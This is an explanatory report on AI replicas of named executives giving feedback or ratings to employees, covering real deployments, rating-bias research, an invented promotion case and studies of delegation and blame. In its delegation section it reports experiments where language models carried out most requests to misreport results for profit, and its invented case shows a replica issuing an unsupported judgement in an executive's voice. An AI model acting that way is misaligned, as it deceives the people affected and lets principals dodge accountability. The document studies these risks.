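# Delegating managerial authority to AI replicas of specific executives

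## What an executive replica is and how companies use it

An executive replica is an AI system that speaks or decides as one named leader, in text, voice or video. That leader is its principal, the term lawyers and economists use for a person on whose behalf someone else acts. A typical replica combines a general language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, with a store of the principal's speeches, writing and recorded remarks. Some add a synthetic voice or a moving likeness. Companies were using replicas to present financial results by 2024, and by 2026 several had made them available to their own staff. At least one replica now comments on employees' work in the name and manner of an executive who may never have seen it.

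### Replicas that deliver a prepared text

On 24 April 2026 Sam Sidhu, chief executive of the Pennsylvania bank Customers Bancorp, let an AI clone of himself open the quarterly call with analysts. The clone spoke for nearly half an hour about loans, deposits and the bank's plans for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (2026). Sidhu told the analysts about the clone later in the call and took their questions himself. The bank's finance chief said that he had delivered his own presentation.

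Sidhu called this a first for a public company, which is doubtful. *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone lead* (Burleigh, 2026) lists Eric Yuan of the video-conferencing company Zoom among the chief executives who had already sent a double to an earnings call. The Swedish payments company Klarna had also used an AI version of its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, to announce its third-quarter 2024 results (Fortune, 2025). Klarna's avatar opened by identifying itself as an avatar, according to Quartz, whereas Sidhu's audience found out afterwards.

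Presentations like these involve little delegation. Sidhu's clone read remarks the bank had prepared, and Sidhu and Yuan both took questions in person, since these might need unscripted answers. A marketing executive at the cloud-storage company Wasabi similarly delegated little by using an avatar to address the Tokyo sales team in Japanese. By contrast, a replica that converses with staff has to compose its own answers, and nobody approves them before employees hear them.

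### How much authority a replica carries

The uses inside companies differ mainly in how much authority the replica's output has over the person who receives it. That output ranges from practice comments that an employee may ignore to a decision that could end their job.

| Use | What the employee receives | Companies known to do it, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Practice comments before a meeting with the real executive | Uber |
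| Answering questions | Guidance in the executive's name | Circle, SMBC Group |
| Collecting complaints | A hearing in place of the executive's own | Klarna |
| Feedback | An informal judgement of the employee's work | SMBC Group; Meta has one in development |
| Formal rating | A score or grade on the employee's record | None known |
| Binding decision | A ruling on pay, promotion, discipline or dismissal | None known |

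Uber's "Dara AI" has the least authority. According to Fast Company's *Meet DaraAI* (March 2026), chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said on a podcast that some teams had built an AI version of him and rehearsed their presentations with it before giving them to him. He had heard about it from a member of his team, and he joked that his staff would not let him see the code, according to HCAMag's *Uber staff are using an AI clone of their CEO*. The teams apparently built the replica without his involvement, and nobody is bound by its comments. If it wrongly predicts what Khosrowshahi will ask, the team loses some preparation time and soon discovers the mistake in the real meeting. Uses that give a replica more authority lack this built-in check.

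At Circle, a company that issues stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency), the replica began as a writing assistant. Chief executive Jeremy Allaire built it with Anthropic's model Claude, using his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), the drafts impressed him so much that he opened the "Jeremy Allaire skill" to all of Circle's more than 1,000 employees. Staff can use it to work through ideas before bringing them to him. Allaire describes it as available to anyone "who wants to have a dialogue with me", which encourages employees to treat its answers as his own even if he would not give them.

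This kind of guidance can therefore have more influence than its informal status suggests. eWeek's *Meta’s Reported AI Zuckerberg Bot Would Let Staff Talk to the CEO* argues that answers in a chief executive's tone could change what employees take to be official direction. Kenny Pyle, a technology analyst at the human-resources association SHRM, asks whom an employee should follow if the replica's advice differs from their manager's. Employees can't tell from the organisation chart, because the replica isn't on it. A cautious employee might well follow the replica because it sounds like the chief executive.

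During a period of budget cuts, Klarna's marketing chief, David Sandström, gave employees a telephone number they could call to complain to an AI imitation of his voice. He called it a "venting machine". Entrepreneur's *Have a Complaint?* reports that he designed it to stay agreeable, apologise quickly and assume responsibility, and that he wanted the complaints out of his meetings. Klarna later built a similar line for customers using Siemiatkowski's voice. The company transcribes those conversations and sends them to its product teams, according to Mind the Product's *Meet the new AI CEO* (2025). Entrepreneur does not mention a similar process for employees' complaints. If there was none, the software apologised to employees for decisions that Sandström or his colleagues had made, but did not pass their complaints to anyone who could act on them.

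The best-documented replica that judges employees' work belongs to SMBC Group, one of Japan's largest banking groups. Its "AI CEO" imitates the group's president, Toru Nakashima, as a chatbot and as an avatar. The project started in December 2024, and the group introduced the system in July 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Expansion of 'AI CEO' and 'AI Boss' in Japan*. SMBC Group's *Inside SMBC’s AI CEO and Beyond* describes how employees use it. Sales teams test client proposals on it, and employees ask it for career advice or ask small questions they would hesitate to raise with a supervisor. They can also upload slides and documents to get what Tomoya Hasebe, the executive behind the project, calls "quite blunt feedback".

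Blunt comments on a slide deck are already an evaluation in the broad sense, meaning any judgement about an employee's work, from an informal remark to a rating, a promotion or a dismissal. They are a mild form of it, since the employee chooses to ask for them and SMBC Group does not say that they go to a supervisor or into a personnel file. Hasebe says the feature has been surprisingly popular, but this is weak evidence of how employees feel about it, because he gives no usage figures and the bank hopes to be known as a leader in AI.

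Meta's project could bring feedback from a replica to a far larger workforce of about 79,000 people. The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026), a Financial Times report from April, describes a photorealistic, animated version of the company's founder that would talk with employees in real time. Meta was training it on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking about strategy, and planned to add images and his voice. Zuckerberg was personally involved in training and testing it. A single unnamed person said it could offer staff "conversation and feedback", and the report does not specify whether the feedback would concern an idea, a document or someone's performance. The work was at an early stage in April, and no launch had been reported by early December 2026.

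No company is known to let a replica of a named executive issue formal ratings or decide on pay, promotion, discipline or dismissal. This is limited reassurance, because the press hears about replicas that companies want to show off or that a chief executive mentions on a podcast, and a quiet trial inside a personnel department would probably go unreported. The technical step from giving feedback to issuing ratings is also small, since a system that criticises a presentation can be told to grade it.

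Companies also have a motive to expand their use of replicas. Pyle suggests that if employees could rely on a cloned chief executive's feedback, some layers of management might become obsolete. Sam Liang, who runs the transcription company Otter.ai, has been developing a "Sam-bot" to handle the roughly 90% of meeting content that he considers routine. An executive may well count comments on a junior employee's work as routine, even though the employee probably does not.

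### What an executive replica is not

Many managers already use AI to evaluate staff without a replica. In a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway, which TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reported in October 2026, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. In a similar survey a year earlier, 41% had used it to draft or revise reviews. Even a manager who pastes in the text unread still chooses to send the review and puts their name to it, and the employee knows whom to ask about it. A replica's comment, by contrast, goes out under the principal's name without the principal having to do anything.

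The same software may or may not be a replica, depending on how it is used. *What Mark Zuckerberg's AI sidekick could teach CEOs about leading by example* (Zillman, 2026) describes Zuckerberg's second project, an AI agent that helps him get information faster. The agent does not address anyone as him, so it is not a replica. Allaire's system was not a replica while it only drafted text for him to check, but it became one when he let employees talk to it.

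Replicas also differ from algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. A warehouse system that scores staff on their speed, or a ride-hailing platform that suspends drivers whose ratings fall, has real power over people's income, but it acts for a company and does not imitate a particular person. The known replicas closely imitate a specific executive and have hardly any formal power. Research on algorithmic management is therefore only partly relevant to replicas, because it shows how people react when software judges them but much less about how they react when the software sounds like their chief executive.

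Some AI systems have executive titles but do not replicate a specific person. In July 2025, the Japanese drinks company Kirin Holdings began an experiment in which several AI "executives" take part in management meetings. Kirin trained them on board minutes, internal documents and market data, and gave each a speciality such as finance or digital technology. None of them represents a named person. SMBC Group's planned "AI Boss" would not represent a specific person either. It would draw on product data, customer records and the know-how of many employees to suggest what a client might need.

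### Accountability, legitimacy and fidelity

Formal authority can also grow out of informal use. Suppose a replica tells an analyst that her proposal shows poor commercial judgement, and her manager sees the exchange and repeats the remark in her annual review. The replica's comment is now on her record, although nobody decided that the replica should rate staff.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, answer questions about it and bear the consequences. The analyst could turn to the executive whose name the comment carries, the manager who repeated it, the team that built the system or the company, but each has some reason to say another is responsible. The law settles part of this, but knowing that the company has a legal duty does not help the analyst find someone who can explain the remark to her. Sandström's double cannot be accountable either,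 because it could produce the words of someone taking responsibility but could not bear any consequences.

Another question is whether she and her colleagues should be expected to accept such a judgement. Legitimacy is workers' belief that whoever evaluates them has the right to do so and should be heeded. Quartz cites a Quinnipiac poll from early 2026 in which only 15% of Americans were willing to have an AI program as their direct supervisor. The poll asked about AI supervisors in general, and people might be more willing to accept a copy of a leader they know and respect, or might find it more insulting. Lou Shipley, who teaches at Harvard Business School, offered his students meetings with his AI double but found that they wanted to meet him. By contrast, Hasebe reports that SMBC Group's staff like the blunt comments, which they ask for and can ignore. Direct research is scarce, though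 one experiment has tested messages from an AI trained on a chief executive.

The analyst might also doubt that the executive would agree with the remark. Fidelity is how closely a replica's judgements and reasons match those its principal would give or endorse, and it is hard to check. Kazuki Hyodo, who worked on SMBC Group's system, praises its "really rare level of fidelity". The one formal test the bank describes used more than 300 queries to check, before release, that the replica's answers were safe and appropriate. A replica could pass that test and still misjudge what Nakashima would think of a set of slides, and the employee who uploaded them would have no way to tell.

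## How a replica is built and how it evaluates an employee

An executive's replica needs a record of the executive and evidence about the employee's work to evaluate an employee. It uses these to produce a judgement and usually a reason for it. Companies have published little about how their replicas do this. The best evidence comes from university researchers' replicas of ordinary people, and from experiments in which language models graded essays, job applications or samples of work without imitating anyone. None of these studies had an executive's replica evaluate real staff.

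### Collecting the principal's record

Speeches, interviews and podcasts are the easiest material to obtain. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes start-ups, including Personal AI, Delphi and Tavus, that turn leaders' speeches and meetings into chatbots, voice agents and video avatars. But public statements show more about how leaders talk than about how they judge staff. A chief executive may tell a conference that she values boldness, but she is unlikely to explain there why she promoted one bold manager and passed over another. Hours of such material can therefore give a replica her vocabulary but no examples of the decisions it is supposed to imitate.

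Past reviews and promotion memos are closer to the task of evaluating an employee, but there are fewer of them, and they leave out context the manager never wrote down. For example, a manager who wrote "not ready this year" may have known about a reorganisation she could not mention, or had the budget for only one promotion.

An executive's frankest opinions of colleagues probably came up in conversations that nobody recorded, or in messages that a careful company would remove before building the replica. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a replica of the paper's lead author built from his private messages. He filtered out the sensitive conversations before the system received them, which was a sensible way to protect his friends. A company that did the same with an executive's messages would lose much of the evidence about how she judges people.

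### Connecting the record to a model

A replica runs on a general language model, called its base model. Engineers can steer this model with written instructions, let it draw on a searchable store of the principal's words, or train it further on those words. Many systems combine these methods.

Wellyanto and colleagues' replica used instructions and a searchable archive of 434,085 messages from six platforms, about 39% of which the author had sent. Software cut the conversations into passages of 500 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and indexed them by meaning. Each time someone wrote to the replica, the software found the 50 passages closest to the current conversation and added them to the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. The prompt ran to about 31,000 tokens. Old messages took up 25,000 of these, and the rest included 1,500 tokens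 of instructions, a 3,300-token autobiography, a description of the author's writing style and his scores on a personality test. The model was an ordinary version of Google's Gemini, so anything personal in its replies had to come from the prompt.

A searchable store makes a replica easier to check. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains that the system can show which passages it retrieved, so a reader can compare the answer with them. In the basic design, however, the search selects passages by their resemblance to the question, and the language model plays no part in it. A question about promoting an engineer will bring up passages that mention promotions and engineers. If the principal's most relevant past decision concerned a salesperson and used quite different words, the replica will answer without it.

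Further training, or fine-tuning, adjusts the model's internal settings so that it writes more like the person. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with retrieval, using ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Fine-tuning helped more with everyday chat, where style matters most, and retrieval helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. When asked what films the volunteer liked, the fine-tuned model gave a short reply in the right tone about mysteries and science fiction. The retrieval version named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like him. Combining the two methods worked best. A company that judges its replica by how much it sounds like the boss may therefore focus on fine-tuning, even though retrieval does more to reproduce the boss's opinions.

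People who do not know the principal well are easily convinced. Guo and colleagues simulated a volunteer's answers. Seven of his friends picked his real answers as the most plausible more often than any simulated ones, but five strangers who had read only a basic profile preferred some of the simulations. That study was tiny and used a small model. Wellyanto and colleagues' replica ran on a larger model and was more convincing to friends. In 7 of 10 rounds, friends mistook the replica for the author when the alternative was a human friend imitating him. In 13 of 20 rounds, they correctly chose the author over the replica. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance.

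The players in that game discussed how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper or stop a runaway train, which tested the replica's manner but hardly tested its judgement of other people. *TwinVoice* (2025) similarly criticises much of the earlier research on replicas of individuals for concentrating on style. Most employees in a large company are like Guo and colleagues' strangers. They have heard the chief executive at staff meetings but have never watched her weigh up a promotion, so they would struggle to notice when her replica gets one wrong.

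### Adding a voice and a face

In the simplest design, a synthetic voice or an animated likeness reads out text that the model has composed. The delivery can change how an employee takes a judgement without improving the judgement itself. A firm tone may make a tentative comment sound like a reprimand. If a replica pauses before criticising someone's work, the employee might also assume that it has given the case some thought. Wellyanto and colleagues' text-only system waited at least ten seconds before replying and then displayed its answer at 40 words a minute, to imitate a person reading, thinking and typing.

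*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI manager supposedly awarded a bonus to the best player in a group task. Although the choice was random, a human-like appearance changed what people thought of the manager.

### How the base model fills the gaps

No executive's record covers every employee and every kind of work. Where the record has gaps, the base model still produces a plausible answer in the executive's voice. Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) warned that such clones can hallucinate, or make things up fluently. Builders can instruct a model not to do this, and Wellyanto and colleagues told theirs to avoid biographical details that it could not verify. Such an instruction is easier to apply to facts than to judgements. For example, whether the executive has ever worked in Osaka has a definite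 answer that the record either contains or lacks, but an employee's readiness to lead a team is a matter of opinion, and a language model can always generate an opinion.

A replica's answers can come largely from the base model. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict how that person would respond in new studies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, these replicas averaged 0.748, the same model with no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629. The base model alone achieved nearly nine-tenths of the replicas' improvement over random answers. The personal data helped more with distinguishing individuals, and an executive's memos may be a better guide to staffing decisions than survey answers are. On matters the memos don't cover, though,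 an executive's replica still relies largely on the base model.

Base models also have their own leanings. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten of them on six workplace topics, and all ten leaned the same way on every topic. They favoured female managers, older workers, remote work, the four-day week and AI-assisted hiring, and regarded candidates with career gaps as equally capable. Many executives would agree with much of that list, but one who wants everybody in the office might have a replica that praises an employee's remote working arrangements because nobody put her view into the record.

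A model also has a default manner. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), an unadapted model gave most of its advice in the style of a "Healer". Training on human advice broadened its range but introduced new kinds of error, such as gloomy replies where the human adviser had been stoical. A replica of a blunt executive could therefore be too gentle, and correcting this could make it harsh in the wrong places.

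### Supplying evidence about the employee

A replica evaluates an employee from a file, which may contain a self-assessment, project reports, sales figures and comments from colleagues. The file will rarely show who calmed an angry client or quietly fixed someone else's mistake. Human managers miss such things too, and their ratings have other flaws, but they can ask around, whereas a replica depends on what someone has uploaded.

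The style of the documents can also affect the result. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for fifty candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine models score the candidates in 414,000 evaluations. When the evaluators saw only the letter, they consistently preferred some writing models to others, and they most rewarded letters that closely matched the job advert. When they also saw the CV, the largest average advantage for any writing model fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points on a ten-point scale. Even so, in the worst pairing, about two of 25 stronger candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that had written their letters, and a similar number lost theirs to ordinary scoring noise.

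Those candidates all used AI. Someone who writes without it may do worse. Pagan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time. If employees' self-assessments work like cover letters, a replica would favour those that echo the role description, and perhaps those that an employee drafted with the replica's base model. Hard facts such as delivery dates should weaken the effect, as the CVs did.

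### Producing a rating

Language models rank pieces of work tolerably well but vary widely in where they set the pass mark. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) tested 33 combinations of model and set-up on AI-written answers to workplace tasks. Workers with experience of each occupation had already rated the answers on a nine-point scale, where 7 meant good enough to use without edits. When a worker had rated two answers differently, the median combination agreed on the better one about 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The combinations passed between 3.0% and 97.9% of answers as acceptable, while the workers passed 61.1%. Some disagreement was inevitable because only one worker had rated each answer, but random disagreement would not make a model harsher or more lenient on average. If staff reviews work similarly, the engineers' choice of model and prompt could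 affect the number of promotions more than the principal's own standards do.

A replica's strictness can also change without anyone at the company deciding to change it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 977 Portuguese-language essays on a 1,000-point scale. The strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. A routine check of correlation with human scores would have missed this gap, because all twelve correlated about equally well. Moving from one version of a model to the next shifted scores by up to 133 points. Rewording the grading instructions had little effect on the models' order of strictness in Portuguese, but changed it considerably on a second set of essays in English. Averaging repeated gradings made the scores more consistent but no more accurate. A supplier's update between two review seasons could therefore make a replica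 hold employees to a new standard even though the principal's views had not changed.

A replica may underrate top performers, because models tend to avoid the ends of a scale. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 openly available models score 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6. Of the models' scores, 97% were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human raters' scores. The models gave an average of 4.0 to essays that humans had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans had scored 1. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies that found the same pattern when models graded summaries and dialogue. Stronger commercial models may do better. The best that Rangel and Davalos tried, Claude Fable 5.1, agreed with human raters about as closely as human raters agree with each other, though on only 50 essays. The researchers also reached that level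 with open models by combining the scores of the three best with essay length and adjusting the result to fit 100 human-scored examples. To correct a replica in the same way, an executive would have to score many cases personally, doing some of the work that the replica was meant to take over.

Length affects ratings in ways that are hard to predict. Rangel and Davalos's models gave the shortest fifth of essays about half a point too much and the longest fifth nearly 0.8 points too little. Other research found that models give wordy writing higher ratings, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends telling them to penalise unnecessary length. That instruction could have worsened the errors on the school essays. A company would have to find out whether its own replica favours short or long writing.

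The order in which a model sees two candidates can also affect which one it prefers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests running each comparison twice with the order swapped and, if the preference flips, declaring a tie or asking a person. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) notes that when models judge computer code, their judgments are sensitive to order and show a good deal of randomness. It also notes that models do better on tasks with explicit criteria, which a judgment like "ready for a leadership role" lacks.

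Demographic bias can depend on small details of wording. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models acting as recruiters scored female candidates 0.82 points lower on a ten-point scale when the job advert used assertive rather than more communal language. Male candidates' scores did not change. This contrasts with the preference for female managers in *BiasLab*. The two studies differ in their methods and probably in their models, but together they suggest that asking a replica about women in management would be a poor test of how it scores them.

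### Explaining the rating

A model explains a score the way it writes everything else, by producing plausible text, so the explanation might not describe what led to the score. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, found this while preparing an experiment. When they asked ChatGPT to grade a caption on three criteria at once, it sometimes gave several criteria the same grade and justification. They solved the problem by asking about each criterion separately. A similar remedy tried by Sunkavalli halved the tendency of one general impression to influence all the partial scores.

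A human reviewer may not catch a bad explanation. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review screen can anchor reviewers on the model's score, make unsupported reasons look authoritative and lead them to confirm the result without reassessing the evidence. A replica adds to the pressure to agree because it gives its reasons in the first person as a senior executive, and a personnel officer may not feel free to tell the chief operating officer that her reasoning is weak.

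### How employees adapt

Almog and colleagues' main experiment measured how workers behave when they know that an AI will judge them. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures and told each worker that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would award the bonuses. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters on average against 229) and spent less time on them (85 seconds against 94). Their captions were slightly worse for a given length, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, whether humans or a model graded them. These workers were also almost twice as likely to use outside tools. But grading everything by AI cost only $11.67 plus a day of programming, compared with $6,480 for the human graders.

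Job applicants also adapt to AI interviews. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) examined online discussions of these interviews. One applicant reported having "smiled like a maniac, nailed the keywords", and others had language models write their answers.

Neither group faced a copy of a known person. Employees who do could also study the principal's favourite phrases in the same speeches used to build the replica. If the replica also gives informal feedback on drafts, as SMBC Group's does, an employee could revise a self-assessment until the replica's feedback is favourable and then submit it for the formal rating. Some of that revision might improve the employee's work, but the rest would improve only the self-assessment.

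### The project lead: an invented case

Suppose a hospital equipment company has built a replica of its chief operating officer. The replica's data store contains her conference talks, three years of her messages and 34 memos about past promotions. A project lead applies to become a programme manager. The personnel department uploads the role description, his self-assessment, comments from four colleagues and two years of his status reports, and asks the replica for a score out of five and a reason. He needs a 4 to be promoted. The officer has not seen his file, but the replica gives him a 3 and advises against promoting him. It explains, "He brings problems to me too quickly. I need programme managers who settle things themselves."

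An engineer searches the officer's records and finds no talk, message or memo in which she criticises anyone for bringing her a problem. According to the status reports in the project lead's file, he twice referred late deliveries to her. She had told all project leads to do this at a meeting after a hospital ward opened late, but nobody took minutes and the instruction isn't in the reports.

The engineer then checks which passages the replica retrieved. One comes from a talk in which the officer praised people who "own the outcome". Another is a memo in which the officer turned down an earlier candidate as "not ready to run things alone". The officer meant this as a kindness, because the candidate had privately asked to stay in her job for another year and did not want her team to know. Neither passage is about reporting problems, but both fit a general preference for self-reliance, and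 they gave the replica some of the officer's phrasing.

Next, the engineer removes everything about the officer and gives the file to the base model, much as Peng and colleagues did with their survey questions. The base model also gives the project lead a 3, with the comment that he should resolve more issues himself before escalating them. The criticism therefore came from the base model's general idea of a good manager, and the officer's records made it sound like her.

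The late deliveries don't explain the score either. When the engineer deletes both of them from the status reports and runs the replica ten more times, it still gives a 3 in nine of the runs, now with the explanation that the project lead lacks visibility with senior clients. The engineer then restores the deliveries and connects the same records to a different base model, which gives the project lead a 4. The project lead missed his promotion mainly because the replica used one supplier's model, which scores more strictly than the other.

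The engineer could work this out only with the original file, a log of the retrieved passages and access to the exact version of the base model. A company may not have all of these a year later. Wellyanto and colleagues can no longer run their replica, because they destroyed its index of messages at the end of the study and the version of Gemini it used is obsolete. If the company could no longer run the officer's replica either, the remark about bringing problems too quickly could stay on the project lead's record with nobody able to trace it.

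## What happens to responsibility when a leader delegates

In the hypothetical case, a chief operating officer's replica turned down a project lead whose file the officer had never opened. Many real leaders would hesitate to delegate a judgement like that. Experiments suggest that leaders who delegate may behave differently, and that other people may blame them less for the result. Almost all of this research covers human delegates or AI systems that aren't modelled on a particular person, so applying it to replicas requires some inference.

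### What leaders are willing to hand over

*Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 2,507 participants, of AI assistants that contact staff on a manager's behalf. All four were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. None of the assistants imitated the manager, so they were not replicas.

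In the first study, 206 American managers imagined that their company offered an assistant to collect feedback from their direct reports. On average, they said they would use it 44% of the time and ask in person otherwise. Only 16.5% ruled the assistant out altogether. Raveendhran and colleagues treat the 44% average as reluctance because it is below 50%, but there is no reason to expect an even split. When the managers explained why they would sometimes avoid the assistant, 53% mentioned showing staff that they cared, and 28% mentioned keeping control.

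The researchers then tested both concerns. They had 1,199 adults imagine managing a team of 20 and showed them either a warm or a distant email that ChatGPT had written to an overwhelmed employee. People who saw the warm email would use the assistant 32% of the time, compared with 22% for those who saw the distant one. Telling people that managers could fully control the assistant made less difference, raising the figure from 24% to 29%. A replica that uses the executive's own phrasing might seem warmer still, which could weaken the objection that leaders raise most often. However, the participants judged the email only from the sender's side, and no overwhelmed employee received it.

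Some of the hesitation applies to any delegate. In the third study, 302 managers considered having an assistant pass on routine messages such as schedule updates and project timelines. Those offered an AI assistant said they would use it 41% of the time, compared with 49% for those offered a human assistant. The managers expected the AI to convey less care, but they did not expect to have significantly less control over it. Even with a human assistant, managers wanted to handle about half of the messages themselves, so Raveendhran and colleagues' conclusion that the reluctance is specific to AI holds only for the gap between the two figures.

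The fourth study came closest to a real decision. The researchers told 599 managers that a questionnaire had picked them to lead an online team, which did not exist. For each of six topics, the managers chose whether to collect feedback by talking to each team member themselves or by having an AI assistant call the members. They gave the assistant 71% of the operational topics, such as deadlines, but only 31% of the sensitive ones, such as bullying.

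None of the four studies asked managers to let AI tell an employee that their work was poor. Such criticism probably belongs with the sensitive topics, since it can affect someone's pay and pride. If so, most leaders would rather deliver a formal rating themselves but might let a replica comment on a slide deck. That fits what companies are known to do so far. A sizeable minority might still delegate the rating.

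### How delegation changes a leader's conduct

Leaders usually say they delegate to save time or use someone else's expertise, but they may also want to distance themselves from an unpleasant choice. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly decided how much money to share with another person, or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. One explanation is that the principal feels less responsible for the outcome, while the agent feels he is only carrying out orders.

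Software can provide the same distance, depending on how people instruct it. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) describe 13 experiments, many of them built around a simple temptation. Participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make more money by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them:

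| How participants instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train it on | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The less precisely people had to spell out the lie, the more of them cheated. The results were much the same whether they had to use the machine or chose to.

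Nobody has repeated this with performance ratings, but the temptation is easy to imagine. Suppose a company wants to spend less on bonuses. An executive might refuse to write "give no more than one person in ten a 4", because that would plainly be rationing presented as assessment. She might be much more comfortable telling her replica to "hold a high bar this year", and the low scores would follow without her asking for them.

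Participants were less tempted to cheat when they gave instructions in ordinary language, which is how people commonly steer replicas, than when they used the dial. They requested some cheating in about a quarter of these instructions, and did so about as often with human agents as with machines. But human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% of these requests in the die task and about 60% in a similar task about declaring income for tax. These models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often.

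A personnel officer may refuse to mark down a good employee to meet a budget, and a company loses that safeguard if a replica does the scoring. Written prohibitions could replace some of it. Köbis and colleagues found that the most effective measure was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of each user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well. A replica's mandate, the written statement of what it may say or decide, might therefore need to forbid lowering scores to save money, since an instruction to be fair would probably not be enough.

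### How blame moves to a delegate

Delegating can also protect a leader from other people's anger. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in groups of four to divide 20 points worth real money. The first player could choose a fair split of five points each or an unfair one that gave nine points each to the first two players and one each to the others, or could leave the choice to the second player. One of the other two could then give up a point to take as many as seven from the rest of the group.

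The players who could punish mostly went after whoever had made the final choice. On average, they took these amounts after an unfair split:

| How the unfair split came about | Taken from the first player | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The first player delegated and the second chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The first player left the choice to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

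Avoiding punishment was a strong motive for delegating. When nobody could punish, 17% of first players delegated, compared with 56% when somebody could. Those who delegated could also expect more points after punishment: 5.93, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, first players delegated more often in the later rounds, but the punishers never learned to hold them more responsible.

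Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring each player's responsibility by how much that player's action raised the probability of the unfair split. In their main experiment, 39% of groups ended up with that split, and second players chose it 40% of the time when they had the choice. Delegating therefore raised the probability from 39% to 40%, and the second player's decision raised it from 40% to 100%. By this calculation, the first player was only about 2% responsible, but about a quarter of the points that punishers took from the two players came from the first. Even so, the measure predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions.

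The die is a closer parallel to a replica, because it is not a person and has nothing to lose. Its responsibility under the measure is always zero. But the punishers took only 2.98 points from first players who had used the die, compared with 4.64 from those in the same version of the experiment who had chosen the unfair split themselves. They took very little of the difference from the second player instead, so the total punishment was lower. Employees might treat a replica differently from a die, because a replica gives reasons for its decisions.

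A leader who makes a harsh decision and delegates only the announcement may be punished more than if she had announced it herself. In Garofalo and Rott's experiment, reported in *Shifting blame?*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson told recipients how much money they would get. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson delivered an unfair decision. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the way the spokespersons delivered the decision. If the same applies to replicas, an executive who has decided to cut someone's bonus should not send her replica to tell them.

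### When the delegate is a machine

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people go easier on someone who delegated to a machine. Participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether to rely on their own answers or on a delegate's. For some, the delegate was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm the researchers had programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. The result determined another player's pay, and that player could then reward or punish the person who made the choice.

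When the result was bad, people who had delegated to the algorithm fared significantly better than those who had delegated to a person, but the choice of delegate made no difference when the result was good. The participants did not seem to expect this, and they were no more eager to delegate to the algorithm than to a person. An executive could therefore benefit from the effect without having planned to.

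Other results are less clear. Feier and colleagues cite an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people who shared a decision with a machine felt about as responsible as those who shared it with a person. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025), people held selfish decision makers more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a person's, but punished them no differently. One possible reason is that advice takers still make the final choice, whereas Feier and colleagues' participants had given it up. If so, using a replica would do little to protect an executive from blame if she reads and signs its draft rating, but might protect her more if she lets it issue the rating.

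### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned, so neither its makers nor its operators can fully predict it. Some of its actions may therefore harm people even though no one can fairly be blamed.

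The project lead's missed promotion looks like an example. The officer, the engineers and the supplier of the base model could each honestly say they had not foreseen the remark on his record.

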